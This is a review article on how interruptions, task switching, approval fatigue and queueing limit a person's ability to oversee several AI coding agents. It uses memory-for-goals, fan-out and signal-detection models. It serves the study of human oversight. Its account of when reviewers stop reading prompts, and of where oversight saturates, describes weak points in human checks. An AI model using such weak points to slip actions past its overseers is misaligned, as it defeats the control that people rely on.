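# Interruptions, task switching and the reliability of human oversight of AI systems

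## What counts as an interruption, and how AI tools interrupt the people who oversee them

An interruption is an event that makes a person suspend one task for another before finishing the first. A ringing phone, a colleague at the door or a message on a screen can be an interruption. Psychologists and human-factors engineers (people who study how humans work with machines) have run experiments on interruptions since at least the 1980s, and have studied them in offices, hospitals and cockpits.

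AI tools have become a steady source of interruptions. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a job in many steps, such as editing files or running commands. It may interrupt its user to request permission, ask a question or report that it has finished. Some people now run several agents at once. Each agent session is a *stream*, meaning one continuing source of automated output or requests. An alarm channel in an intensive care unit is also a stream. Having several streams open tends to break working time into many short stretches on different tasks, which is called *fragmentation*.

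*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers who supervise coding agents, describes a typical case. A developer has three agent sessions open. One builds a feature in the frontend (the part of a program that users see), one fixes a bug in the backend (the part that runs on the server), and one writes tests. The developer answers a question from the backend session while the other two carry on, then reviews the frontend result and sends a follow-up request. Besides getting all three tasks done, she has to notice when an agent has made a mistake or is about to, and stop it.

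### One interruption, step by step

Suppose the developer is halfway through reading the frontend session's changes when she gets a notification that the backend session needs approval to run a command that alters the database. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides such an episode into stages. Her review is the *primary task* because it is interrupted, and the request is the *secondary task* because it interrupts, regardless of which matters more. The notification is the *alert*. The *interruption lag* is the time between the alert and the start of the secondary task, when she might finish the function she is reading and note her place. She then opens the backend session, recalls what the bug was, reads the command and decides whether to approve it. The *resumption lag* is the time from the end of that work to her first action back on the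 review.

The interruption lag gives the person being interrupted a chance to prepare. Trafton and colleagues cite earlier research showing that office workers strongly tend to reach a logical stopping point before they turn to an interruption. People can also use the lag to rehearse what they were just doing or to fix in mind what they were about to do next. The researchers interrupted 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory during a planning game about tanks, fuel and ammunition. Eight participants got a warning eight seconds before each interruption, and nine got none. The software also removed some obvious cues to where participants had left off, by returning the mouse cursor to a corner and deactivating every window. The warned group prepared more, judging by what they said aloud, and resumed the game faster, though the other group sped up with practice. The experiment was small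 and measured how quickly people resumed the game, so it leaves open whether interruptions make anyone's decisions worse.

Unlike a phone, which stops ringing if nobody answers, an agent's request usually stays on the screen, so the developer can extend the interruption lag as long as she likes if she accepts that the agent will sit idle. One programmer whom Long and colleagues interviewed described late responses as "wasting my agent's time", which suggests that people feel some pressure to answer quickly even when they don't have to.

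The developer may forget to go back to the review, or go back to the wrong place and treat the second half of the function as read. She may also approve the database command without checking it properly, because her mind is still on the frontend. Laboratory studies mostly measure performance on the interrupted task, but for an overseer, errors in the interrupting task may well be more dangerous.

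A *switch cost* is the extra time and errors on a task that follows a different task, compared with repeating the same one. It arises even without an interruption, for instance when the developer finishes one review and starts an unrelated one. The resumption lag arises only when she returns to a task she had suspended. Trafton and colleagues cite evidence that interruptions can also improve performance by relieving boredom.

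### Interruptions from outside, from oneself and from waiting

The database request came from outside, but people also interrupt themselves. The developer might break off her review without any alert because she has started to wonder what the test session is doing. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) describes first-hand a "background vigilance" that never quite relaxes because some unwatched session may be going wrong. This is one practitioner's experience rather than a measurement, but it explains why silencing notifications alone would not give the developer an unbroken hour.

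Waiting for an agent also leads people to switch tasks. An agent may need several minutes for a job, and a person with nothing to do in the meantime finds something else. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation and found that idle time consistently prompted them to open further sessions, most commonly running three at once. One developer, who runs five or six at a time, reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, suggests that users set up a desktop alert for when the agent needs them, so that they can switch to other tasks. The wait then causes one switch away and another back when the alert comes. If the new task is another agent session, it brings more waits.

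### What the overseer has to keep in mind

Engineers use the term *supervisory control* for work in which a person plans, monitors and corrects automated systems rather than doing the task by hand. The idea predates AI agents, and Long and colleagues adapt it to programming by dividing the work into *coordination* and *monitoring*. Coordination means dividing the job among sessions and keeping them from overwriting one another's files, while monitoring means noticing which session has finished, failed, stalled or requested something. All 14 developers they interviewed described both as a burden.

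Monitoring depends on *situation awareness*, which means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it is likely to do next. In the backend session, the developer would need to know that the system is changing a table, that the table holds live customer records, and that the next step will probably delete the old copy. A developer who knows only that a table is being changed can describe the session accurately and still approve a step that loses customer records.

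All of this draws on *working memory*, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about now. *Cognitive load* is the demand that a task places on it. A person overseeing three sessions has to keep track of three goals, three sets of earlier decisions and three rough estimates of how far to trust the output. The volume of text adds to the load. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a single agent working without pause writes code 3.5 to 10 times as fast as a person can read it.

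*Fan-out* is the number of automated systems that one person can keep usefully busy. A person can have a high fan-out without understanding what the systems are doing. Osmani puts his own limit at three or four sessions, and reports that he gets more code he is willing to merge from three sessions he reviews well than from six he half supervises.

### How AI tools interrupt, as of late 2026

The oldest and mildest form of interruption is the unrequested suggestion, such as a completion that appears while a developer types or advice that an assistant volunteers. The developer does not have to respond, but she does have to look at the suggestion or deliberately ignore it.

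An *approval prompt* is a request from an AI system for permission to take a specific action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode stops the agent before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's sample prompt, for a harmless command that runs a project's tests, shows the command with a short description and offers four answers: yes; yes, without asking again for commands of that kind; yes, with a switch to automatic review; and no. Three of the four let the command run, and two of those also reduce later prompts. The second answer saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository (the project's shared store of code), so a developer who picks it in a hurry to get back to her review also approves commands of that kind in those sessions.

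Approval prompts are becoming less common in this product. By November 2026, new sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code started by default in *auto mode*, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or look dangerous. Some actions still bring up a prompt. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and does not replace review of sensitive operations. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. The June 2026 version of *Codex app features*, a guide to its coding app, describes an optional automatic review that handles eligible approval requests in some workspaces.

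Clarifying questions are a different kind of request, because the agent needs information and a yes or no may not be enough. For example, an agent might ask whether a program should skip a faulty record or abandon the whole import. To answer well, the developer has to recall what the import is for. Auto mode also reduces these questions, because it steers the agent towards continuing without asking. This spares the developer an interruption, but the agent then makes a choice that she might have wanted to make.

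Completion notices don't require approval, but they give the user a lot of work to check. By default, the Codex app notifies the user when a task finishes or needs approval while the app is in the background. Long and colleagues found that even without a message, an unexpected delay, such as a deployment that should take three minutes and has passed ten, often made developers go and look. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but developers missed them most consistently, sometimes discovering much later that an agent had been stuck.

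Running several sessions at once multiplies all of these interruptions. Anthropic's product announcement *Agent view in Claude Code* describes the earlier way of managing parallel agents as many terminal tabs and an "overloaded mental ledger". Agent view instead provides a single screen that groups sessions by whether they need input, are working or have finished. Anthropic says the user can read a session's question there and reply without opening the full conversation, but to approve an action, the user has to open the session. Replying from the shared screen saves time, but the user sees less of the context when answering.

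### Time lost, strain, output and judgement

Studies of interruption measure different things, and people often cite a result about one as if it applied to another. *Time lost* is the resumption lag plus any other time the interruption takes. *Strain* is how stressed, tired or hurried the person feels. *Output* is the amount of work done, such as coding tickets closed. *Quality of judgement* is whether the person still tells good actions from bad ones.

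A tool can increase output and reduce effort without making people feel better able to intervene. Long and colleagues built a dashboard for supervising parallel agents and had 16 developers do short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, developers completed tickets at a 63% higher rate, supervised on average one more agent at peak, and reported less effort in keeping track. They reported no significant gain in control or in success at redirecting the agents. These last results reflect only how the developers felt, and a person can feel in control while missing errors.

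Measuring a reviewer's judgement directly takes two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of dangerous items that the reviewer stops, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the reviewer stops. Suppose the developer answers 200 approval prompts, of which 4 are dangerous. If she approves everything, she is right 98% of the time, but her hit rate is zero. If she refuses everything, her hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100%, and no work gets done. A study that reports only overall accuracy or response speed therefore cannot show whether a reviewer is careful or has stopped reading.

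Judgement matters because products and laws depend on a human check. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article sets no limit on how many systems a person may watch or how often those systems may interrupt them.

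None of this is binding yet. An amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These are in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and so include Article 14. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. It is also unclear what a standard for oversight would contain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists among the unsolved problems how to define when oversight is effective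 and when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

### What the word "fatigue" lumps together

*Alert fatigue* and *approval fatigue* are everyday names for declining attention to frequent alerts or approval prompts, whatever the cause. The decline has at least four possible causes.

*Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. After seeing the same grey box eighty times, the developer presses the key before she reads the command, even if she isn't tired. A *vigilance decrement* is a decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they keep watch. After watching the test session for an hour without seeing an error, she misses the one bad line. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability justifies. It can be deliberate, as when she decides that the backend agent is good enough that she no longer needs to read its work. Light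 checking isn't always complacent, though, since a glance may be enough if an agent almost never errs and its errors are easy to undo. *Overload* is more demand than a person can meet in the time available, as when all three sessions need an answer at once.

Osmani describes how he expects most developers to find their limit. A developer starts well with two agents, adds a third and a fourth, and by noon is "just accepting output". Any of the four causes could explain this, and his account gives no way to choose between them, but they should respond to different changes. A prompt that looks new should help a habituated reviewer pay attention again but do little for an overloaded one. A rest should help a reviewer who has been watching for a long time. Closing two sessions relieves overload immediately, while complacency may persist until the agent makes a visible mistake.

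The difference matters in practice now that coding tools have automatic review built in. If a second model handles the routine requests, the developer sees fewer prompts, which should reduce both habituation and overload. But she then spends long stretches overseeing agents that almost always behave correctly, with a rare exception that the second model has missed. A vigilance decrement or complacency would be expected under those conditions.

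## Theories of attention and memory: why switching tasks costs time and accuracy

Switching to a new task and returning to an old one make different mental demands, and psychologists explain them with separate theories. They study switching to a new task with the *task-switching paradigm*, a family of experiments in which people alternate between very short tasks.

### How psychologists measure a switch

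Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010), in *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, trace the method for studying task switching back to 1927, when the psychologist Jersild gave people lists of numbers. On some lists they did the same calculation throughout, such as adding 6 to every number. On others they alternated between two calculations, such as adding 6 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next. Researchers have since repeated this comparison with many pairs of tasks, and people take longer on the mixed lists. But people also have to keep two rules in mind on a mixed list instead of one, so the extra time may not come from switching.

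Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, got round this problem by having each task come twice in a row. Participants saw a letter and a digit together, such as G7, in one of four squares on a screen. In the upper squares they judged whether the digit was odd or even, and in the lower squares whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. Each new pair appeared in the next square clockwise, so participants always knew which task came next. They had to keep both rules in mind throughout, and the first trial of each task differed from the second only in following a switch. Participants were slower and made more errors on the first trial. When the task changed every four trials instead, the cost still appeared only on the first trial after the switch.

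Time to prepare reduces the switch cost but does not remove it. The cost fell as the gap before the next stimulus grew to 0.6 seconds, but a large cost remained even at 1.2 seconds. Psychologists call this remainder the *residual switch cost*. Monsell's (2003) review, *Task switching*, reports the same pattern across studies. Kiesel and colleagues cite one experiment in which 58 milliseconds of cost remained after 800 milliseconds of preparation.

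Other versions of the experiment more closely resemble the work of overseeing AI agents. Participants still show a switch cost when they choose which task to do next, so checking another session can slow a developer even when she decides to do it herself. Participants also slow down briefly when a cue interrupts a run of trials, even if it only tells them to continue the same task. Keeping several tasks ready slows people even on trials where the task stays the same, and this *mixing cost* tends to be larger than the switch cost (LaPlume et al., 2022). If the mixing cost also occurs outside the laboratory, having three open sessions would slow a developer down even while she stays with one of them.

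At 58 milliseconds each, 200 switches would add less than 12 seconds to a day's work. The rules in these experiments fit in a sentence, while a developer who changes sessions has far more to remember, so she surely loses more time per switch. We can't tell how much more from letter and digit tasks.

### Two explanations of the switch cost

To do any task, a person needs a *task set*, which specifies which features of the stimulus matter, which responses are possible and which response goes with which feature. One explanation of the switch cost is that putting a new task set in place takes time. Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans proposed a version of this explanation in 2001 that has two steps. In *goal shifting*, the person replaces the old goal with the new one, which she can do in advance. In *rule activation*, she loads the rules of the new task, which she can do only once the stimulus appears.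 The second step would account for the residual cost.

The other explanation is interference. The old task set stays active after the switch and competes with the new one, and a stimulus people encountered in the old task can bring that task back to mind.

There is good evidence that reconfiguration and carry-over from the old task both contribute to the switch cost, as Monsell concluded. Rogers and Monsell found that longer gaps between trials reduced the cost when the gap was constant through a block, but not when it varied at random. If the old task set simply faded with time, the unpredictability shouldn't have mattered, so participants must have been preparing actively. In other experiments, a cue announces each task, and researchers can lengthen the pause before it. People can't prepare during this pause because they don't yet know which task is coming, but the switch cost still falls,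 which fits an old task set that fades.

The cause of the residual cost is harder to settle. De Jong proposed that people prepare fully on some trials and not at all on others, so that the average looks like partial preparation. This fits the data well, but low motivation doesn't seem to explain the failures to prepare, because the share of fully prepared trials hardly rose when Nieuwenhuis and Monsell paid participants to respond faster. Some researchers doubt that switching needs a special mechanism, because preparation also speeds up trials on which the task repeats. Kiesel and colleagues left the question open.

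On either account, similar tasks should cause more trouble, so an overseer can use this lesson before the question is settled. Rogers and Monsell found that responses slowed and switch costs rose when the display contained a character belonging to the other task. Approval prompts from different sessions share a layout and a set of answer keys, and the same command can need a different answer in each session. For example, deleting a table is routine in the test session but disastrous in the backend session. Psychologists call a stimulus *incongruent* when it requires different responses under different tasks. Applying the idea to approval prompts is an inference, since participants in these experiments judged letters, digits, colours and the like.

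Mayr and Kliegl (2000), in *Task-Set Switching and Long-Term Memory Retrieval*, found that the switch cost was also larger when the new task required people to recall particular past events than when it required only general knowledge. A developer who opens the backend session needs both kinds of memory. She knows in general what a database command does, but whether to allow this one may depend on what she told the agent an hour ago.

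### The memory-for-goals model

Participants in task-switching experiments learn what to do next from a cue or a fixed rule. But a developer who returns to a suspended review has to remember what she was doing, so explaining how she resumes it requires a theory of memory.

Earlier computer models of problem solving often kept goals in a *stack*, which works like a pile of plates. A new goal goes on top, and when the person finishes it, the previous one is underneath, intact. If human memory worked that way, returning from an interruption would be easy. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and get mixed up with one another. In their model every goal has an *activation*, a measure of how readily it comes to mind, and at any moment the most active goal is the one the person retrieves. They calculate it as

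m = ln(n/√T)

where m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has recalled the goal, T is the number of seconds since she formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Recalling a goal raises m, and time lowers it.

The formula simplifies an equation from ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. In the full equation, each past recall contributes 1/√t, where t is the time since that recall, and m is the logarithm of the sum. If the n recalls are spread evenly over the goal's lifetime T, the sum is about 2n/√T. Altmann and Trafton drop the 2 because it adds the same amount to m for every goal.

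In the model, a person who forms a goal first rehearses it about ten times a second. After 1.5 seconds, the number of rehearsals, n, is 15, and the goal's activation, m, is ln(15/√1.5) = 2.51. She then stops rehearsing and gets on with the work. Seven seconds after she formed the goal, m has decayed to ln(15/√7) = 1.74.

Old goals decay in the same gradual way, so they are still around to cause *interference*. Altmann and Trafton define the interference level as the expected activation of the most active old goal. If a person forms a goal every t seconds and rehearses each one n times, it is roughly

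ln n − ½ ln t − s ln(1/(2s) − 1)

where s is the size of the random fluctuation in activation, which they set at 0.3. For a new goal every 7 seconds and 1.5 seconds of rehearsal, the interference level is 1.86, so a fresh goal at 2.51 stands 0.65 above it. Doubling the rehearsal to 3 seconds lifts the fresh goal to 2.85 but the old ones to 2.55, and the lead shrinks to 0.30. Rehearsing too much now makes it harder to concentrate on the next thing. A faster pace of work also hurts. If a supervisor forms new goals twice as often, the interference level rises by 0.35, whatever the goals are about.

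Altmann and Trafton tested the model on existing data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and must hold several subgoals in mind. In the model, the best rehearsal time was one to two seconds per goal. Participants took 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that required planning, which is enough time to rehearse the goal and work out the next one. The model fits this one data set reasonably well, but nobody interrupted the participants, so the data don't test the account of interruptions that Altmann and Trafton derived from the model.

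### A worked example

Suppose the developer is reading the frontend changes and notices that the page calculates a price in the customer's browser. She decides to check whether a customer could change the price before paying. Over 25 seconds she recalls this goal 10 times, so its activation is ln(10/√25) = 0.69.

Then the backend session requests approval for a database command. She works on that for 60 seconds without thinking about the price. Her original goal is now 85 seconds old, and its activation is ln(10/√85) = 0.08. She has recalled the new goal, deciding whether the command is safe, 20 times in those 60 seconds, so its activation is ln(20/√60) = 0.95. When she goes back to the frontend window and tries to remember what she was doing, the database command comes to mind, even though she has already dealt with it.

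Because of random fluctuation, this won't happen every time. With s at 0.3 and only these two goals competing, the price check would come to mind on about one attempt in eight. Even that estimate is too high, because the simplified formula assumes that recalls are spread evenly over the goal's life, and here they all came before the interruption. On the same scale, the full equation gives the suspended goal an activation of about −0.53. Altmann and Trafton treat zero as the level below which a person can't retrieve a memory without help.

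The developer could keep the price check active in memory by rehearsing it. By the simplified formula, she would need to recall it 14 more times during the interruption to make it as active as the new goal, and each recall would take her attention off the database command.

A cue costs her less. In the model, seeing something that she associates with a goal adds to that goal's activation, which psychologists call *priming*. To put the price check back on top, a cue has to add more than 0.87. One that added 1.0 would bring the right goal to mind a little over half the time, and one that added 2.0 about 93% of the time. (These sizes are only illustrations.)

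For something on the screen to be a good cue, she must have noticed it while she had the goal in mind, or the two won't be linked in her memory. It must also be there when she returns, and it should remind her of few other things. The open frontend window is a weak cue because she associates it with everything she has done in that session. A short note beside the line, such as "can the customer change this?", would meet all three conditions if she typed it before she left. In the theory, the interruption lag matters because it gives her time to create such a cue, which fits Trafton and colleagues' finding that people resumed faster after a warning.

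Later work supports parts of the model. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving Tower of London puzzles, which are similar to the Tower of Hanoi, and found that they were slower to retrieve their goals after longer or more complex interruptions. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* extends the equation to *prospective memory*, remembering to do something later, and fits it to data from a classic experiment.

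The evidence that AI products can supply useful cues is weaker. *Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026) tested a phone display for spoken conversations with an AI agent, designed partly on the basis of this theory. The display shows a few topic headings and what the speakers have decided on each. The study interrupted 48 people with a short game mid-conversation and found no reliable difference between this display and an ordinary transcript in how fast or accurately people resumed. Almost everyone picked up the right topic with either one. However, the study could detect only large differences, and a brief chat about everyday plans may be easy to remember without help.

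Altmann and Trafton also apply the model to *postcompletion errors*, in which people finish the main job but forget a last step, such as taking the original out of the photocopier. The main goal is the cue for its steps, so the cue is gone once the person achieves the goal. Someone overseeing an AI agent could make the same error by giving it temporary access to a live database and forgetting to withdraw that access when the job is done. On this account, a notice that the agent has finished is a poor reminder unless it mentions the access.

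### Two streams that both need reading

The memory-for-goals model distinguishes interrupting tasks only by how often the person recalls their goals. The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens's *multiple resource theory* addresses which kinds of task interfere with each other. He proposed that people have several partly separate pools of mental capacity, and that two tasks done together interfere more when they draw on the same pools. *Counting the Wait* (Tan and Nov, 2026) describes two of the distinctions between pools: the sense a task uses, such as sight or hearing, and whether the task involves words or spatial relations.

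Two agent sessions that both need reading and judgement use the same sense and the same kind of material, so the theory predicts strong interference. The developer can't read two texts at once, so she has to alternate, remembering in words what she learned from one session while she reads the other. Watching a progress bar while reading code should be much easier.

A spoken alert would therefore solve only part of the problem. She could keep her eyes on the code, but she would still have to understand one sentence while reading others. Research on driving suggests that tasks can interfere with each other even when they use different senses. Wolter and colleagues cite research in which hands-free phone conversations impaired simulated driving, and an on-road study in which talking at length with an AI agent in the car imposed a load similar to that of a hands-free call. None of this research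 tested two streams of code or approval prompts, where the theory would predict greater conflict.

### Cognitive load and how to measure it

John Sweller and others developed cognitive load theory from the 1980s onwards to explain why some ways of teaching overwhelm learners. It distinguishes *intrinsic load*, which comes from the difficulty of the material itself for a given person, from *extraneous load*, which comes from how the material is presented. Many versions add *germane load*, the effort that goes into learning. Deciding whether a database command will destroy records has an intrinsic load that better design cannot remove, though it is lower for someone who knows the database well. Searching four terminal tabs to find out which table the command affects adds extraneous load, and under the theory this is the load to cut first.

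Researchers disagree about how to measure cognitive load. They usually ask people afterwards how much mental effort they put in. A single rating can't separate intrinsic from extraneous load, and questionnaires that try to do so rely on people being able to tell which of the two made the task hard. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they infer from poor results that the load was too high and then cite the high load to explain the results. They can instead measure how much performance on a second task drops, or physical signs such as pupil size, but these measures don't always agree with the ratings.

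For oversight, the larger difficulty is that people's feelings can change without a matching change in their performance. Tan and Nov had 425 people answer counting questions about pictures and made them wait 10, 30 or 60 seconds halfway through. A display of the time remaining caused more frustration than one of the time elapsed, and waits with no time display felt longer than waits with a countdown. Performance on the rest of the task did not differ significantly across these conditions. The questions were simple and the wait contained no other work, so the result may not apply to an hour of approval prompts. Still, common workload questionnaires count frustration as part of the score, so a higher score may mean that a person is annoyed rather than that she has run out of working memory.

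### Losing the reason for a check

Most of the evidence for these theories comes from tasks much simpler than reviewing an agent's work. The main predictions for a supervisor are as follows.

| Prediction | Task in the experiments | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Her first decision after changing sessions is slower and more error-prone | Classifying letters and digits (Rogers and Monsell) | Response time and errors |
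| Changing sessions costs more if she has to recall what happened there earlier | Short memory tasks (Mayr and Kliegl) | Switch cost |
| A longer or harder interruption makes the suspended goal harder to recall | Tower of London puzzles (Hodgetts and Jones) | Time to retrieve the goal |
| A summary on the screen helps her to resume | Short spoken conversations with an AI agent (Wolter and colleagues) | Time to resume, accuracy and recall; no reliable gain |

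The errors in these experiments were mostly wrong answers to easy questions, such as whether 7 is odd. None of the experiments measured a reviewer's hit rate or false alarm rate.

The theories do, however, suggest where interruptions are likely to do the most harm. The seconds that a supervisor loses on each return to a task mostly just delay her. If she forgets why she began a check, she may approve something she was right to suspect. The model makes such forgetting likely, because the cues on her screen remind her of the general task more than of the specific doubt. The open window reminds her that she was reviewing the frontend changes, but not that she was worried about the price. She resumes reading at the right line, sees that the code is tidy and accepts it.

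She may notice the problem with the price again, since the line is still there. She is much less likely to notice a problem again if her doubt came from somewhere else, such as an odd message in another session that has since scrolled out of sight. She gets no signal that she has forgotten anything. Her resumption lag might even be short, because resuming a general review takes less thought than resuming a specific suspicion. An experiment that timed only her return to the task would then record a quick recovery.

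## Mathematical models of one person overseeing many streams

A developer running one agent delays it by a minute if she spends a minute remembering where she was. If she is running five, the other four may be waiting too. Engineers have modelled this problem since the early 2000s, first for people directing several robots and later for people directing drones and AI agents. The older models estimate how many machines one person can keep running, and they assume that the person makes good decisions. Engineers have tried to include the person's mistakes in newer models.

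### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built their estimate of fan-out on two durations. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator needs to set it going again. Fan-out is then

FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an agent runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the developer's attention. While it runs, she can attend to four other agents for 3 minutes each, so the fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. She gets back to the first agent just as it stops, so she has no idle time.

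Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat this number as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Say the frontend agent runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the developer's time, the test agent runs for 20 and needs 2, and the backend agent runs for 4 and needs 3. The frontend and test agents together need 5 minutes, which is longer than the backend agent can run alone, so the backend agent will sometimes be idle.

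Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recovering its context, working out what to do, and giving the command. They expected the first two to grow with the number of robots. To test the equation, they had students race simulated robots through mazes for prize money. Interaction time is mostly thinking, which they couldn't observe, so they calculated it from the equation and checked whether it stayed the same when the interface did. It mostly did. The most capable robots worked 3.3 times as long per command as the simplest, and fan-out rose from 1.5 to 5.1, but the calculated interaction time hardly changed. However, when the researchers varied the speed of one type of robot, interaction time was about 40% higher with 4.4 robots active than with 1.6. So the equation probably overstates how many extra robots a person can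 manage when each one becomes more independent.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for the operator (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the developer needs an extra minute to recover each agent's context, and each agent spends another in the queue, the fan-out drops from 5 to 12/(3 + 2) + 1 = 3.4. Cummings and Mitchell count context recovery as part of interaction time, which gives the same total. They also include the time an operator takes to notice that a machine needs her. In their simulator study with 12 participants, this was the longest wait, averaging 264 seconds compared with 35 in the queue. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator.

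A notification should shorten that unnoticed wait when a coding agent stops and asks, but it doesn't help when the agent keeps working in the wrong direction. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that quickly approaches its target while heading into a dead end. Likewise, a coding agent may run for 12 minutes on a misunderstanding that began in the second minute. Its neglect time is then 2 minutes, which gives a fan-out of only 1.7, but the developer can't know this without looking.

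Fan-out also rises when people skim. A developer who approves everything after ten seconds has a fan-out of 73 by the formula. The studies behind the equation measured output as the number of machines kept moving. A tool that raises fan-out may also reduce developers' understanding. After using the dashboard that Long and colleagues built for parallel agents, some developers felt less familiar with the code because the tool did the tracking they used to do.

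### The queue in front of the reviewer

The basic fan-out formula assumes that requests arrive neatly one after another. Real requests bunch together, and queueing theory describes what happens then. The simplest model, called M/M/1, has a single server and requests that arrive at random, with service times that also vary at random. If the average review takes S minutes and the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of her time, the average wait before a review starts is

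S × ρ/(1 − ρ)

With 3-minute reviews and 12 requests an hour, the developer is busy for 36 minutes of every hour, so ρ is 0.6 and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. With 18 requests an hour, ρ is 0.9 and the wait is 27 minutes. A 50% increase in requests makes the wait six times as long because she can clear a backlog only in her idle time, which falls from 24 minutes an hour to 6.

This is an *open* queue, in which new requests keep coming however many are already waiting. If agents stop while they wait, the queue is *closed*. When four of six agents are in it, only two can send new requests. The textbook example is a mechanic who looks after a fixed set of machines. *Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Computer Systems And Communication Networks* (Pattipati, 2004) gives the rule that when a machine joins a closed queue, the queue is on average as long as it would be if that machine weren't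 in the set.

The rule lets us work out the answer by adding one agent at a time. A single agent that runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of review spends a fifth of its time under review. With two agents, one that stops will therefore find 0.2 agents ahead of it on average, so its wait and review together take an average of 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 minutes. This gives the average queue for two agents, which gives the wait for three, and so on.

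| Agents | Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait (minutes) | Average wait in an open queue at the same rate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.0 | 55% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 69% | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 80% | 3.7 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 17.7 | 88% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 99% | 15.2 | 562 |

Delays are much milder in the closed queue, but agents sit idle while they wait for review. Going from six agents to ten adds only about two reviews an hour, nearly triples the wait, and leaves the developer with no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In this example, the developer passes 70% with her fifth agent.

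The queue stays closed only if she lets agents wait. If she fills idle time with new sessions, as the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues did, the number of agents grows with the delay, and her queue begins to behave like the open one.

Automatic review shortens the queue by reducing the number of requests that reach a person. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) models a service desk where a chatbot handles some requests and passes the rest to a person. The more resources the operator puts into the chatbot, the fewer requests reach the person later. In the open queue above, the average wait falls from 27 minutes to 2.5 if a second AI model settles half of the 18 requests and the remaining reviews still take 3 minutes each. If the second model settles the easy requests and the difficult ones take 5 minutes each, the wait is 15 minutes.

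In all these queues, the time the reviewer spends on a request doesn't depend on how many are waiting, and she always decides correctly. A real person can shorten the queue by reading less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for agents acting faster than people can review, and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails. A short queue may therefore mean either that the reviewer is keeping up or that she has stopped reading the requests.

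### Signal detection: ability and willingness to refuse

To tell these cases apart, a model has to represent the decision itself. *Signal detection theory* does this for any task in which a person looks for something, such as a faint sound or a tumour on an X-ray, in noisy evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers who must spot an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

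Suppose each approval prompt gives the developer an impression of how dangerous it is. Harmless requests produce impressions scattered around a low average, and dangerous ones produce impressions scattered around a higher average. The two ranges overlap, so some harmless commands look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations. It describes how well she can tell the two apart. Her *criterion* is the point above which she refuses. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people judging whether images showed hazards, calculates sensitivity as

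d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If she stops 84% of dangerous requests and 16% of harmless ones, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

The best place for the criterion depends on how common danger is and on what each kind of mistake costs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. She should refuse when her impression is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one, where

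β = (harmless requests per dangerous request) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Dangerous requests | β | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 85% | 17% |
| 1 in 50 | 4.9 | 58% | 3.6% |
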